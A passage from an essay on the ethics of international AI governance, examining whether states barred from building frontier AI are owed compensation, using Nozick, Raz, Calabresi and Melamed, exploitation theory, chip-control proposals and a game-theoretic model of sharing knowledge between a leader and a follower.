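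A country might also be owed a share of AI's benefits without a contract. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), many frontier models learned from research papers, public biobanks, scientific software and open experimental data. A country that paid for part of that research could claim a share of the proceeds whether or not it was free to build. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions another possible ground, the argument that everyone in the world should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. On that argument, the country has a claim as soon as others build dangerous systems, even if no one has forbidden it to build its own.

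The same paper contrasts this with treaties that work more like deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of a country's genetic resources share the benefits with it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes a moral case for global sharing from an exchange. Under a Nagoya-type deal, the benefits are given in exchange for the resources, so a builder state could not also count them as compensation for the loss of the right to build.

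How much this test excludes depends on one's view of justice. In *Compensation and redistribution*, a companion essay, Goodin calls compensatory justice "profoundly conservative" because it restores an earlier distribution, whereas redistribution is meant to change it. Someone who thinks every country already has a claim to an equal share of AI's gains will count very little of what is shared as compensation, while someone who recognises no such claim will count nearly all of it. Negotiators are unlikely to settle that disagreement, but they could at least exclude whatever the builder states had already promised in contracts, aid pledges or earlier treaties.

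### Goods without a common scale

All these calculations put control and money on one scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that some goods cannot be ranked this way. He calls two goods incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a legal career with slightly better pay would have to be better than the musical one. Yet the person may still be undecided, which suggests that the two were not equal.

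A minister might be similarly torn over an offer of $2 billion a year for the right to build. If raising the offer to $2.1 billion left her just as torn, then she did not value the right and the $2 billion equally. But she may not know what the right will be worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers explain apparent incommensurability by ignorance, and others by the vagueness of words like "better". Because AI is so unpredictable, ignorance could explain much of her hesitation.

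Raz also argues, without relying on hesitation, that refusing certain trades is part of valuing certain things. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, sets out this argument for friendship and money before criticising it. Most people would refuse a cash offer to end a friendship and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks these responses show respect for the friendship and help make it a friendship. He argues that people who respond this way must believe that neither friendship nor money is better and that the two are not equal. They cannot believe that money is better or equally good, and if they believed that friendship was better, they should be glad to buy friends, which they are not. On his view, someone who puts money first makes no mistake of reason but is incapable of having friends.

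Raz allows that people may take a better-paid job far away and see less of their friends. Work and friendship legitimately compete within a life, and moving for a job does not put a price on the friend the way a direct payment does.

Chang grants that a person who would give up a friend for a dollar does not know what friendship is. But surely someone can believe that a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. She also points out that incommensurability is symmetrical. It applies to money as much as to friendship, so it is hard to see how it shows special respect for friendship. A person might refuse the dollar simply because friendship is vastly more valuable. These objections defeat the claim that friends must hold a particular theory of value, but not the more modest point that a readiness to sell something cheaply can show that one does not value it properly.

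States do trade control for money. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, and governments lease land for foreign military bases today. These cases suggest that states can put a price on some parts of their control. But a government can sell what its people would have kept, and the inhabitants of Alaska had no say in the sale. States also seem to care whether an exchange is direct or indirect. Members of the European Union accept common rules partly for economic gain, and they get a vote on those rules. An offer of cash for a few seats in a national parliament would cause outrage, even if the seats had little effect on policy. Similarly, a country might accept a limit on building AI as its part in a shared safety regime but reject the same limit in exchange for payment.

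People can still choose reasonably in such cases. Goodin objects that talk of incommensurability makes hard choices too easy. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. If neither option was better, Goodin says, the student might as well have tossed a coin. Raz would answer that there are good reasons for each option, so the student is justified in choosing either. Amartya Sen similarly holds that a choice can be justified as long as it is not worse than any alternative. Chang thinks the options in such cases are often comparable, and adds that a person can create new reasons for sticking to one of them by committing to it.

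That kind of commitment matters because a series of reasonable choices can end badly. Suppose the country gives up its right to build for a large payment, trades the payment for a weaker right to build only medium-sized models, and then gives up that right for a smaller payment. It might defend each exchange because neither option was clearly better, yet it would end with no right to build and less money than it was first offered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome's answer is that choosing between two options also settles how the chosen one compares with inferior versions of the other. A country that chose the large payment over the full right should therefore not trade the payment for a weaker right, unless it now rejects its original decision.

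If control and money are incommensurable, no sum is fully equivalent to the right to build, but a state could still have good reason to accept payment. Its acceptance would not prove that the payment had compensated for the loss. The builder states would have to defend the exchange on other grounds, such as that state's freedom to refuse and the fairness of the terms.

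## Whether a restriction may be imposed if compensation is paid

Some states may refuse the bargain on any terms. Builder states could then try to stop them from building anyway, for instance by cutting off their supply of chips, and still send them the benefits. The best-known argument that compensation can justify such a restriction is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, a libertarian, believed that individuals have strong rights against interference, so he needed a special reason for letting some people forbid others from doing things that might turn out to be harmless.

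Nozick's example is a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. He might have a seizure at the wheel and kill someone, or he might drive all his life without hurting anybody. Nozick thinks others may forbid him to drive for their own safety. But in a society that depends on cars, the ban seriously disadvantages him, and taxis cost money, so the people who gain the safety must compensate him for the disadvantage. Nozick calls this the principle of compensation and applies it to actions that "only might harm others". In the bargain over AI, the excluded state is like the driver, and access to a foreign model is like the taxi. Access gives the state many of the benefits it wanted, but someone else owns the model.

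Nozick holds that people may have a right to forbid something only if they compensate those they forbid. This is his reply to the objection that builder states seem to owe nothing if they have a right to forbid a country's project, and should leave the country alone if they don't. Because payment is a condition of the ban, a coalition that stopped the country from building this year and left the money to later talks would have no right to the ban in the meantime. The condition also discourages needless bans. If the extra safety is worth less to the states that want it than the disadvantage the ban causes, they will be unwilling to pay, and Nozick thinks it proper that the ban then lapses.

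### How much the builder states would owe

Nozick distinguishes several amounts of compensation. Full compensation, which he and Goodin understand the same way, covers the whole loss. Market compensation is the price the two sides would have negotiated beforehand, and it is usually higher because the seller gets some of the gain from the deal. For a ban on a risky activity, Nozick requires less than either. The payer has to remove only the person's disadvantage, which Nozick measures against the normal situation.

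Suppose a single scale could measure a country's overall position. The country of forty million would reach 100 by building, the normal position for a country is 70, and the ban leaves it at 40. Full compensation would be 100 − 40 = 60. Nozick's principle requires only 70 − 40 = 30, which brings the country back to normal. If the ban were worth 200 to the builder states, and the two sides would have split the gain equally, market compensation would be 130, halfway between 60 and 200.

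The principle treats richer and poorer countries very differently. A richer country that the ban pushed from 100 to 75 would receive nothing for its loss of 25, because it would still be above normal. A poor country that would have reached only 60 by building, and that the ban left at 55, would presumably receive 5, because that is all it lost from the ban.

Nozick keeps the price low because he considers paying people not to endanger you an unproductive exchange. Someone who buys bread is better off than if the baker did not exist, whereas a blackmailer's victim would be just as well off without the blackmailer. Nozick says a blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet. An author who discovered a secret that would help sell his book could ask for the royalties he would lose by leaving it out, but not for whatever the frightened subject would pay. Similarly, a country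 that planned a frontier model only so that others would pay it to stop would have no claim to compensation. A country that wanted the model for its hospitals would have a claim, but it could not demand 130, because that price depends on how much the builder states fear the project.

The argument is weaker where the builder states gain more than safety. A ban also spares their companies a competitor, and in the earlier example it raised the price of a foreign model from 20 to 50. Nozick discusses a neighbour who sincerely wants to put up an ugly building on his own land. Because the neighbour has a right to build it, paying him to refrain counts as a productive exchange, and he may bargain over the price. Competing with a foreign company violates nobody's rights either. The country could therefore accept Nozick's low price for giving up a danger and still ask for a negotiated price for not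 competing.

Nozick lets the payer provide a service instead of money, and the payer need not cover the whole cost. If a man forbidden to drive spends $6,000 a year on taxis and would have spent $4,500 on his own car, the payer owes him $1,500. Similarly, if access to a model costs 50 and the country would have spent 30 on building, the builder states could charge it 30 for access. But a ban may save a person no money, because the forbidden activity would have taken time and effort instead. If he also has no money to spare, Nozick requires the payer to supply enough to overcome the disadvantage completely. A poor country might have built its model with university staff it already employed, in a data centre it already owned. A discount would not help if the country could not afford the discounted price.

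How much compensation is owed depends on what counts as normal, and Nozick admits that he has no theory of disadvantage. Builder states could argue that a country without a frontier model is already in the normal position, because very few countries have one. The excluded country could answer that a normal state can run its hospitals and defend its networks with tools that nobody can take away. As AI spreads through ordinary work, a country with poor access will fall further below normal. The principle therefore gives an excluded state a much stronger claim to reliable use of AI than to the profits of an AI industry.

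In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield calls the missing theory a "rather serious shortcoming". He also points out that Nozick's measure leaves out what the particular person values. Nozick would let a protection agency stop people from enforcing their own rights if it protected them instead. Handfield imagines a man who loves hunting down those who have wronged him. The ban makes him worse off, but this is not a disadvantage by Nozick's measure, so he receives nothing for the lost thrill. A country that wanted to contribute to frontier AI for its own sake would be in much the same position.

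Handfield tries to explain when an impersonal measure of compensation is fair. He distinguishes rights whose benefits are easy to replace, such as the right to a banknote, from rights whose benefits are not, such as freedom of movement. A standard payment seems fair for the first kind. Goodin draws a similar distinction between compensation that replaces a person's means to their ends and compensation that offers them other ends instead. Handfield concedes that some people may find a benefit harder to replace than most people do, and says he has no entirely satisfactory answer. But he notes that a debtor who is sentimental about his banknotes still has to hand them over. Lost tax revenue is easy to replace, like a banknote, but the wish to control the systems that defend one's country is too common among governments to dismiss as sentimentality.

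### Paying someone to stop doing wrong

Nozick accepts that people owe no compensation for stopping someone from playing Russian roulette on them, and he says the same about residents who stop a nearby factory from using a dangerous process. If training a frontier model exposes everyone to a risk of catastrophe, a state that does it may be more like the roulette player than like Nozick's driver with epilepsy, who is owed compensation for being banned from driving. Paying the state to stop would then reward it for endangering others, and could encourage more states to start.

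Nozick first tried to separate these cases by saying that almost everyone drives, but hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on other people. He saw that this depends too much on how an action is described, since roulette is also a dangerous way of "having fun" and the factory's process is a dangerous way of "earning a living". The same problem arises with AI, because few states train frontier models but every state develops technology and defends itself. He therefore considered what position a ban leaves someone in. A manufacturer with other profitable methods has no claim to compensation, but if the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, perhaps he should receive some. By this reasoning, even a state with a dangerous project might have a claim if the ban left it without any adequate way to use AI.

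Nozick is also readier to allow restraint when a process might go wrong by itself than when harm depends on a bad decision that someone has yet to make. This makes a ban easier to defend if it rests on the fear that a model will escape its developers' control than if it rests on the fear that the country will some day use its model to attack a neighbour.

The objection to paying compensation is most convincing when a ban binds every state. If no state may train a frontier model, each gives up the same dangerous activity for the sake of the others. This lowers what is normal for every state, so lacking a frontier model is no longer a relative disadvantage. States that keep powerful older models would still have an advantage, and the others could reasonably ask to use those models, but they could hardly ask for payment merely for obeying the ban.

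States that exempt themselves from a ban on building frontier AI cannot justify the ban by saying that building it is simply wrong. They have to show that it is more dangerous when others do it, as driving is more dangerous when the driver has seizures. That might be true of a country whose laboratories could not protect their model weights from theft. The states imposing the ban would need evidence about each country, and any state that met the same safety standards as the builders would have a good case for exemption.

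The builder states might say instead that the danger comes from the number of projects. Suppose each project has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 per cent with two projects and about 9.6 per cent with ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰). It could then be reasonable to allow two projects and forbid the other eight, even if all ten were equally careful.

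Nozick considers a similar case, in which many people enforce their own rights by unreliable methods and together create a danger that none creates alone. He says others may act against the total danger, but nobody is entitled to choose who may continue. Those involved could agree to draw lots, and perhaps to let the winners sell their places. He also notes that if the aim is only to bring the total danger below some threshold, paying some people to abstain may be enough, and they would compete on price. Either method would be fairer than letting the two strongest states give themselves the two places. Those two states could compensate the other eight for the disadvantage, but the payment would not be a reason why those eight had to stop.

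Strong states may also be poor judges of their own safety. In Nozick's story of how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, one protection agency outgrows its rivals and forbids outsiders to use unreliable methods of justice on its clients. He expects this agency to regard other people's methods as unreliable even when they are the same as its own, and its judgment is final only because it is the strongest. He still thinks it may enforce that judgment if it protects the outsiders against its clients, charging them less if the ban would otherwise leave them disadvantaged.

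Some libertarians reject this part of the argument altogether. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) contends that Nozick's attempt fails at every step, partly because it relies on a restricted conception of natural rights. The paper recounts a 1969 challenge from the anarchist Roy Childs, who wrote that a state that forcibly shuts down a peaceful competitor has itself used force first. On that view, builder states would commit a wrong by stopping a project that had hurt nobody, and no payment would give them the right to do it. This objection is serious when the risk is small, but a rule that nobody may act until an accident has happened is much harder to accept when the first one could kill millions of people.

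### Consent, a fixed price or no sale

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives a more general account of how the law can protect entitlements. Under a property rule, others can acquire an entitlement only if the holder agrees to sell it at the price offered. Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. If an entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances. The same entitlement can fall under different rules in different situations. A homeowner can usually refuse to sell to a neighbour, but the government may take the house for a road, and a sale the owner makes while drunk is invalid.

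A property rule, applied to the earlier figures, would let the country of forty million refuse any offer below 60 and hold out for as much as 200. A liability rule would let the builder states impose the ban and pay about 60, if the assessors estimated the loss correctly. If the right to build were inalienable, the country could not sell it at any price. Nozick's figure of 30 is lower than a normal liability rule would require because he does not aim to restore the whole loss.

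The compulsory purchase of land shows why a society might prefer a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract with 1,000 owners, each of whom values his parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park. The park would be worth $10 million to the residents, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain. But if enough owners demand more than $10,000, hoping for a share of the extra $2 million, the town will not buy. Some residents may also pretend not to care about the park, expecting others to pay for it. A public body can solve both problems by fixing a price for the land and taxing those who benefit from the park.

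A limit on AI could face the same problem. If it worked only when every capable state joined, the last one to sign could demand nearly all the gain. But far fewer states than landowners would have to agree, and builder states could negotiate separately with the ten countries behind most of the investment in the CNAS index. The Truth on the Market blog post *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarises the usual lesson that property rules suit cases where values are hard to estimate and bargaining is easy, while liability rules suit cases where values are easy to estimate and bargaining is hard. The value of a right to build is extremely hard to estimate, which favours asking for consent, at least from the ten or so countries most likely to use the right.

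Land also differs from AI in what the taker does with it. A town that turns private land into a park creates something the former owners can visit. Builder states would keep doing what they had forbidden others to do, and their companies would profit. Few people would accept the compulsory purchase of a bakery to give the bakery next door more customers. Builder states therefore have a much stronger case for a liability rule when they apply the same restrictions to themselves.

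Calabresi and Melamed offer several reasons for forbidding a sale. The sale may harm third parties, such as the neighbours of someone who sells land to a polluter. People may also want to protect themselves from temptation, like Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. A country could write into its constitution that no government may sign away its right to build, however short of money it is. A universal ban could instead make everyone's protection from frontier AI inalienable, so that no rich state could buy an exemption. Calabresi and Melamed warn that any ban on sales makes some people richer and others poorer, and that this may be the real motive for it.

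### Who sets the price and who pays

When a government takes land, a court can usually check the price against what similar plots sold for, but the price may still be wrong. Calabresi and Melamed describe an owner who says his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may be deeply attached to the place. The government pays the objective value and accepts that it will sometimes pay too little.

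Assessors valuing the right to build would not even have the neighbours' prices to compare, because there is no market in such rights. No world court has automatic authority over both sides, either. If the American and Chinese council in the MIRI draft set the compensation, two likely builder states would be deciding how much they owed. An independent panel, with some members chosen by the excluded states, would avoid that conflict of interest, but it would have to make the same uncertain estimates.

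There are at least two plausible answers to who should pay. Suppose banning ten countries from building AI adds safety worth 500, of which the builder states receive 350 and each of the ten receives 15. The ban also disadvantages each of the ten by 30, so compensation costs 300. Calabresi and Melamed's method would tax everyone who benefits. A 60 per cent tax on the benefits would raise the 300, with the builder states paying 210 and the ten countries paying 9 each. After compensation and tax, each excluded country would be 6 better off than without the ban.

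Nozick holds that those who both impose a ban and benefit from it should pay the compensation. The builder states would then pay all 300 and still gain 50, while each excluded country would be 15 better off. This seems fairer if the ten had no part in the decision. Under either method, the builder states would have a reason to understate how much safety they gained. A complete account of their gains would also include the extra profits their companies made from having fewer competitors. If the builder states could not afford the full amount, Nozick would still let them impose the ban, but they would have to keep paying until their position was roughly equal to that of the states they restrained.

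These calculations assume that every state starts with a right to build and that others must pay to remove it. Calabresi and Melamed treat that starting point as a choice. A society can let people make noise and have their neighbours pay them to be quiet, or it can give the neighbours a right to silence and make noisy people pay for permission. If every country had a right to be free from the risks of frontier AI, the builder states would owe money for the risks they created, even to countries that had never considered building. A state that forbids other countries' projects because they endanger it cannot easily explain why those countries may not charge it for the danger from its own projects.

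## When giving up the right to build is a fair exchange

Builder states do not have to impose a limit on countries that agree to one. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how the builder states got that agreement and on how it divides the gains. If the country of forty million sells its right to build, they can cite its signature as evidence that they met the consent rule, under which an owner may refuse any price. But a signature proves little if the country had no tolerable way to refuse, and a country that signs willingly can still get a bad deal.

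### How a coalition could make refusal costly

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, argued in a post on the forum LessWrong that a ban on superintelligence could work even if some states refused to join, because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them in a couple of plants, with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, the team thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

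Chips that non-members already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Members would gather their own chips in monitored clusters, so outsiders could not rent them remotely for forbidden training. They would also refuse to import AI services from non-members and forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere. A state that still seemed to be moving towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay less of the cost. This is more than the draft agreement promises them.

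The argument is convincing for a country that makes no chips. It is weaker for states that already hold large stocks of chips, and the team says it is vital that those states join. The team also accepts that better algorithms could reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, though it expects a state with little compute to need many years to achieve this.

Under the MIRI plan, the founding members would stop building too. But a coalition that kept building could use the same control over chips to offer the country of forty million access to its models if it signed, and deny it chips if it refused.

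### Offer or threat

An offer promises to make someone better off if they agree, while a threat promises to make them worse off if they refuse. Both definitions need a baseline, and in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Nozick used the normal and expected course of events. "Expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what morality requires, so the same proposal can be an offer under one meaning and a threat under the other.

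If the baseline is what would otherwise happen, the coalition's proposal is partly an offer and partly a threat. Without the coalition, the country would keep buying chips on the open market. Compared with that, access to the coalition's models would make the country better off, and losing the chips would make it worse off. A coalition that promised access and left the chip market alone would be making a pure offer.

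But this baseline is easy to manipulate. Suppose the coalition stops all chip sales to the country and waits two years. Everyone now expects the country to have no chips, so a promise to resume sales in return for a signature looks like an offer. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to, which is never to be beaten. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers should probably be used to classify the proposal.

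According to Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer later held that claims of coercion rest on a conception of rights. On this approach, the coalition threatens the country if refusing would leave the country with less than it has a right to.

Some of the coalition's measures would infringe the country's rights more clearly than others. A chip company can normally turn a customer away. If the coalition stops a willing Korean firm from selling to the country, it is harder to describe this as merely withholding a favour, and seizing chips the country already owns is plainly a threat. The chips' purpose also matters. If training frontier models endangers everyone, no country has a right to chips for that purpose, but a hospital that runs an existing model poses no comparable danger. A coalition that cared only about the danger could sell monitored chips to any state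 that accepted inspectors. If the coalition instead withheld the hospital's chips to make the country sign the whole treaty, the country could reasonably call that a threat.

An offer to share AI's benefits can be coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that, on many prominent accounts, someone who has a duty to help another person, and threatens to withhold the help unless paid, is coercing that person. If every country already has a claim to some share of AI's benefits, then on these accounts a coalition that gave the share only to signatories would be coercing countries to sign.

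Wysocki (2021) looked for a baseline that would sort proposals into offers and threats, and ended up doubting that there is one. But the country may have a complaint even if nobody threatened it. Vrousalis distinguishes coercion from force, and says that people are forced to do something when they have no acceptable alternative. A storm, for example, can force a ship into port without coercing the captain. If a worldwide chip shortage left the country with no other way to run its hospitals, it might have to sign on almost any terms, so its agreement would be little evidence that the terms were good.

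Threats can also be justified, as when the police threaten burglars with arrest. A coalition with good reason to stop a country's dangerous project may be entitled to cut off the chips the project needs. But the country would not have freely consented to the ban, so the coalition would have to defend it as an imposed one and provide whatever compensation that requires.

### Dividing the gains

Suppose the bargain would produce 100 units for the two sides together. Without it, the builder states would get 40 and the country 20. The bargain therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 40 − 20 = 40. If they split the surplus equally, each side gets 20 more than it would without the bargain, so the builder states end up with 60 and the country with 40.

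The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which here is also an equal split. Gains of 20 and 20 have a product of 400, while gains of 25 and 15 have a product of 375. The split would be unequal if each extra unit mattered less to one side the more it had.

Now suppose the builder states deny the country chips, which cuts its outside option to zero. The surplus becomes 100 − 40 − 0 = 60, and an equal split gives each side 30. The builder states end up with 70 and the country with 30. The bargain still produces 100, but 10 units have moved from the weaker country to the builder states.

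Each side is still 30 better off than if the country refused, and the country has 10 more than the 20 it could have had on its own before the chip denial. Both divisions would pass a test that required only that both sides benefit. Yet the country gets 30 instead of 40 only because the other side destroyed the country's alternative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Nash's solution on these grounds, because it takes the starting point as given. Its example is a traveller who needs cash at once because her hotel room has been burgled. With more time she might sell her phone for as much as $1,000, but she can find only one buyer and has to accept far less. Nash's formula divides the gain from the sale without accounting for why she is desperate. The chip case is worse, because the builder states are like a buyer who also committed the burglary. If they had to deny chips for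 safety reasons, they could still divide the gains as though the country's option were worth 20, keeping the added safety and giving up the extra 10.

An equal split of the surplus is not always fair, even from a fair starting point. Suppose someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, he gets 99.9 per cent of the surplus, and an equal split would raise the price to about $500,000. The surplus is large only because the hiker is desperate. If hospitals and power grids came to depend on frontier AI, a country's gain from access would also be enormous, and an equal split would let the builder states demand a huge amount in return.

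### Why a deal that helps both sides can be unfair

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them. Exploitation can make its victim worse off, as slavery does, but it can also leave both sides better off. Vrousalis gives the example of two people who live on common land and earn 5 each. One of them encloses the land and hires the other on harsh terms. The owner now gets 100 and the worker gets 6. The worker gains 1, but an equal division would have given each 53. Most philosophers would call the arrangement exploitative, though they disagree about what makes it so.

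For Wertheimer, a fair price is what a good would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could exploit the other's ignorance or special need. John Locke similarly thought, in the seventeenth century, that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. This gives a fairly clear standard for access to a model. The fair price is what competing suppliers would charge a country that was free to build.

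Wertheimer's competitive-market standard is much less help in pricing the right to build. Suppose a hundred countries competed to sell two builder states a promise not to build, and the builder states needed only some of the promises. The price would fall towards the lowest sum that any of the countries would accept. Vrousalis makes a similar objection with an imaginary society that has perfectly competitive markets, many women and few men. The women work long, hard hours, while the men earn high salaries for very little work. The men seem to be exploiting the women even though competition sets the price. Wertheimer accepted that a price could be non-exploitative but still unjust in some respects.

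In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman (2009) argues that the deepest wrong is extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse. Both conditions must hold. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a desert café that sells water to thirsty walkers for about what other customers pay. The walkers can hardly refuse, but the café does not exploit them, because its gain is moderate. On this view, a coalition that denies a country chips may still make a deal with it, but has a duty to keep its own gains moderate because it has taken away the country's ability to refuse.

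Valdman's account gives less support to a complaint from a country like France, which could refuse and fall back on its own models. Vrousalis retells an example from the economist John Roemer that suggests such a country might still have one. A man with an adequate plot of land agrees to work on his neighbour's better one. He ends up slightly richer, while the neighbour does nothing and keeps most of the crop. The man could easily have refused, but Roemer thinks the neighbour exploits him. France might object in the same way to a treaty that gave it a tiny share of a very large revenue.

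A coalition could reply that an excluded state is to blame for its own weakness, perhaps because it neglected its universities for decades. Vrousalis discusses a version of the ant and the grasshopper in which the grasshopper idles all summer and has nothing to eat in January. The ant sells it food at a very high price, which raises the grasshopper's welfare from 2 to 3 and the ant's from 3 to 12. Vrousalis thinks this is exploitation, regardless of who is to blame for the grasshopper's lack of food. The usual objection is that people have little reason to prepare if they can always buy cheaply later. A middle position would let the ant charge more than usual, up to a limit. The objection about incentives has little force when the coalition's own chip controls caused the country's weakness.

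Vrousalis's own theory is that exploitation is profiting from domination. He looks at why the weaker party complies. Doctors have power over their patients, but a good doctor's patients take her advice for their health, not because of her power. A country that signs because it thinks the ban will make it safer is like those patients. If it signs only because the coalition controls the chips, and the coalition profits, Vrousalis would call that exploitation even if the price were fair. One rough test is whether the country would still sign if refusing had no effect on its supply of chips.

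The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that people often profit from someone else's need without doing anything wrong. A sandwich seller makes money from a hungry customer, which seems fine unless the price is unfair. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that depending on a supplier always means being exploited. But a coalition that has cut off a country's supply of chips is like a seller who first took the customer's lunch, and both Arneson and the philosopher he is answering could condemn that.

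Some philosophers defend deals of this kind with the non-worseness claim, which holds that making a deal cannot be worse than making no deal if both sides gain and consent, nobody else is harmed, and the stronger side had a right not to deal at all. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* similarly argues that valid consent makes many standard examples of exploitation morally acceptable. These arguments would support a coalition that offered access and otherwise left the country alone, but not one that responded to a refusal by blocking the country's trade with others.

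Cancelling an exploitative bargain may not help the victim. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* points out that returning a sweatshop worker to her situation before she got the job would harm her. In the surplus example, cancelling the bargain while the chip denial continued would cut the country's share from 30 to zero. It would be better to pay the country the missing 10, or to restore its chip supply and negotiate again.

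### Which bargains hold by themselves

A fair bargain is of little use if one side breaks it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain that both sides would keep out of self-interest. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making bombs.

The model has two players, a leader and a follower. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, measured in units, and the leader starts with more. They play a series of rounds:

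1. Each player decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. Research may produce a new unit of knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both players.
3. Any discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later round, and the loser bears a cost.
4. If the race is still on, the player with more knowledge decides how much to share.

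In one of their numerical examples, each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 a round. If only the leader has it, the leader gets all of that value, and if both have it, each gets 0.45. Sharing a unit therefore takes 0.45 a round from the leader and gives it to the follower.

Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower does any research or the leader fails to share, the bargain ends for good. The follower gains knowledge about as fast as it would through its own research, without paying for that research. The leader is certain to win the race, and both suffer fewer failures because only the leader experiments.

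Whether both players keep the bargain depends on the gap between them. In the example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each round, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 a round and losing is worth −4. If the follower is one unit behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is two units behind, both players keep the bargain. If it is three or more units behind, the leader stops sharing because it is no longer worried enough about losing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

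When the cost of losing is 1 instead of 4, no gap between the leader and the follower produces a bargain. The follower would accept one however close it was, but the leader would never share. In other cases, where ordinary knowledge is worth little, a distant follower gives up without getting anything in return. A distant follower can still expect a share if its failures would harm the leader enough.

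A bargain that holds in this model need not be fair. The leader shares to keep the follower from racing or to avoid the follower's accidents, regardless of what the follower needs, so the country of forty million, which is far behind, might get nothing. Even a follower that gets a share stops receiving new knowledge once the leader makes the breakthrough. In the example, it then loses 4 in every later round while the leader gains 1. It accepts this only because it expects to do even worse by racing. The model also takes the original gap between them as given, much as Nash's bargaining solution does with outside options.

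Paying the follower in money can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and race. If it pays in instalments, the gap widens, because only the leader is doing research. Eventually the follower may be so far behind that the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing before then. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying sooner, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first payment, so the deal fails. This tends to happen when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is a long way off. In other cases payments work, sometimes where sharing knowledge would not. API access, which Stafford and Trager mention as another way to compensate the follower, would probably also let the gap widen, because it does not pass on the underlying knowledge.

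Chip control weakens this kind of bargain. The leader keeps sharing knowledge because the follower could start racing again, but a follower without chips can't do that. Under the MIRI proposal, a state that withdrew would have to help neutralise its chip clusters over twelve months. This would make a sudden race less likely, but it would also remove the state's threat to resume racing. Controls that help the coalition enforce the bargain therefore leave excluded states less able to respond if the coalition breaks it.

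Stafford and Trager find that their bargain does not always need perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the follower can do research in secret, but using the results openly or causing a failure would reveal it. In some cases the follower would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. In others, such as when the breakthrough is far off or failures would be very damaging, secret research isn't worthwhile and the bargain holds without inspection. In another version, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one unit on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the bargain may collapse through bad luck if the leader discovers nothing for a long time and has nothing left to share. In each version only one side is unable to see what the other is doing, so the results do not show what would happen if neither could.

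Monitoring matters more when both sides have to stop than when only one does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a dangerous race that two firms would each have to give up. If monitoring is very noisy, each firm learns too late that the other has stopped, and racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. If monitoring is precise enough, both always stop eventually, although each would like the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that publishing models' capabilities before release makes joint restraint easier to sustain, because rivals notice cheating sooner. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader never has to stop, so the follower has no such promise to check, which is partly why one-sided restraint is easier to verify.

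*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that voluntary cooperation between two countries fails once monitoring costs one of them more than it gains from cooperating. In the surplus example, the country gains 20 from the bargain while it can still buy chips, so it would leave if its share of the monitoring cost were 25. After the chip denial it gains 30, so it would pay the 25 and keep 5. It would have no reason to leave, even though 5 is less than the 20 it could once have had on its own.

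## Dependence on a supplier and the risk of being cut off

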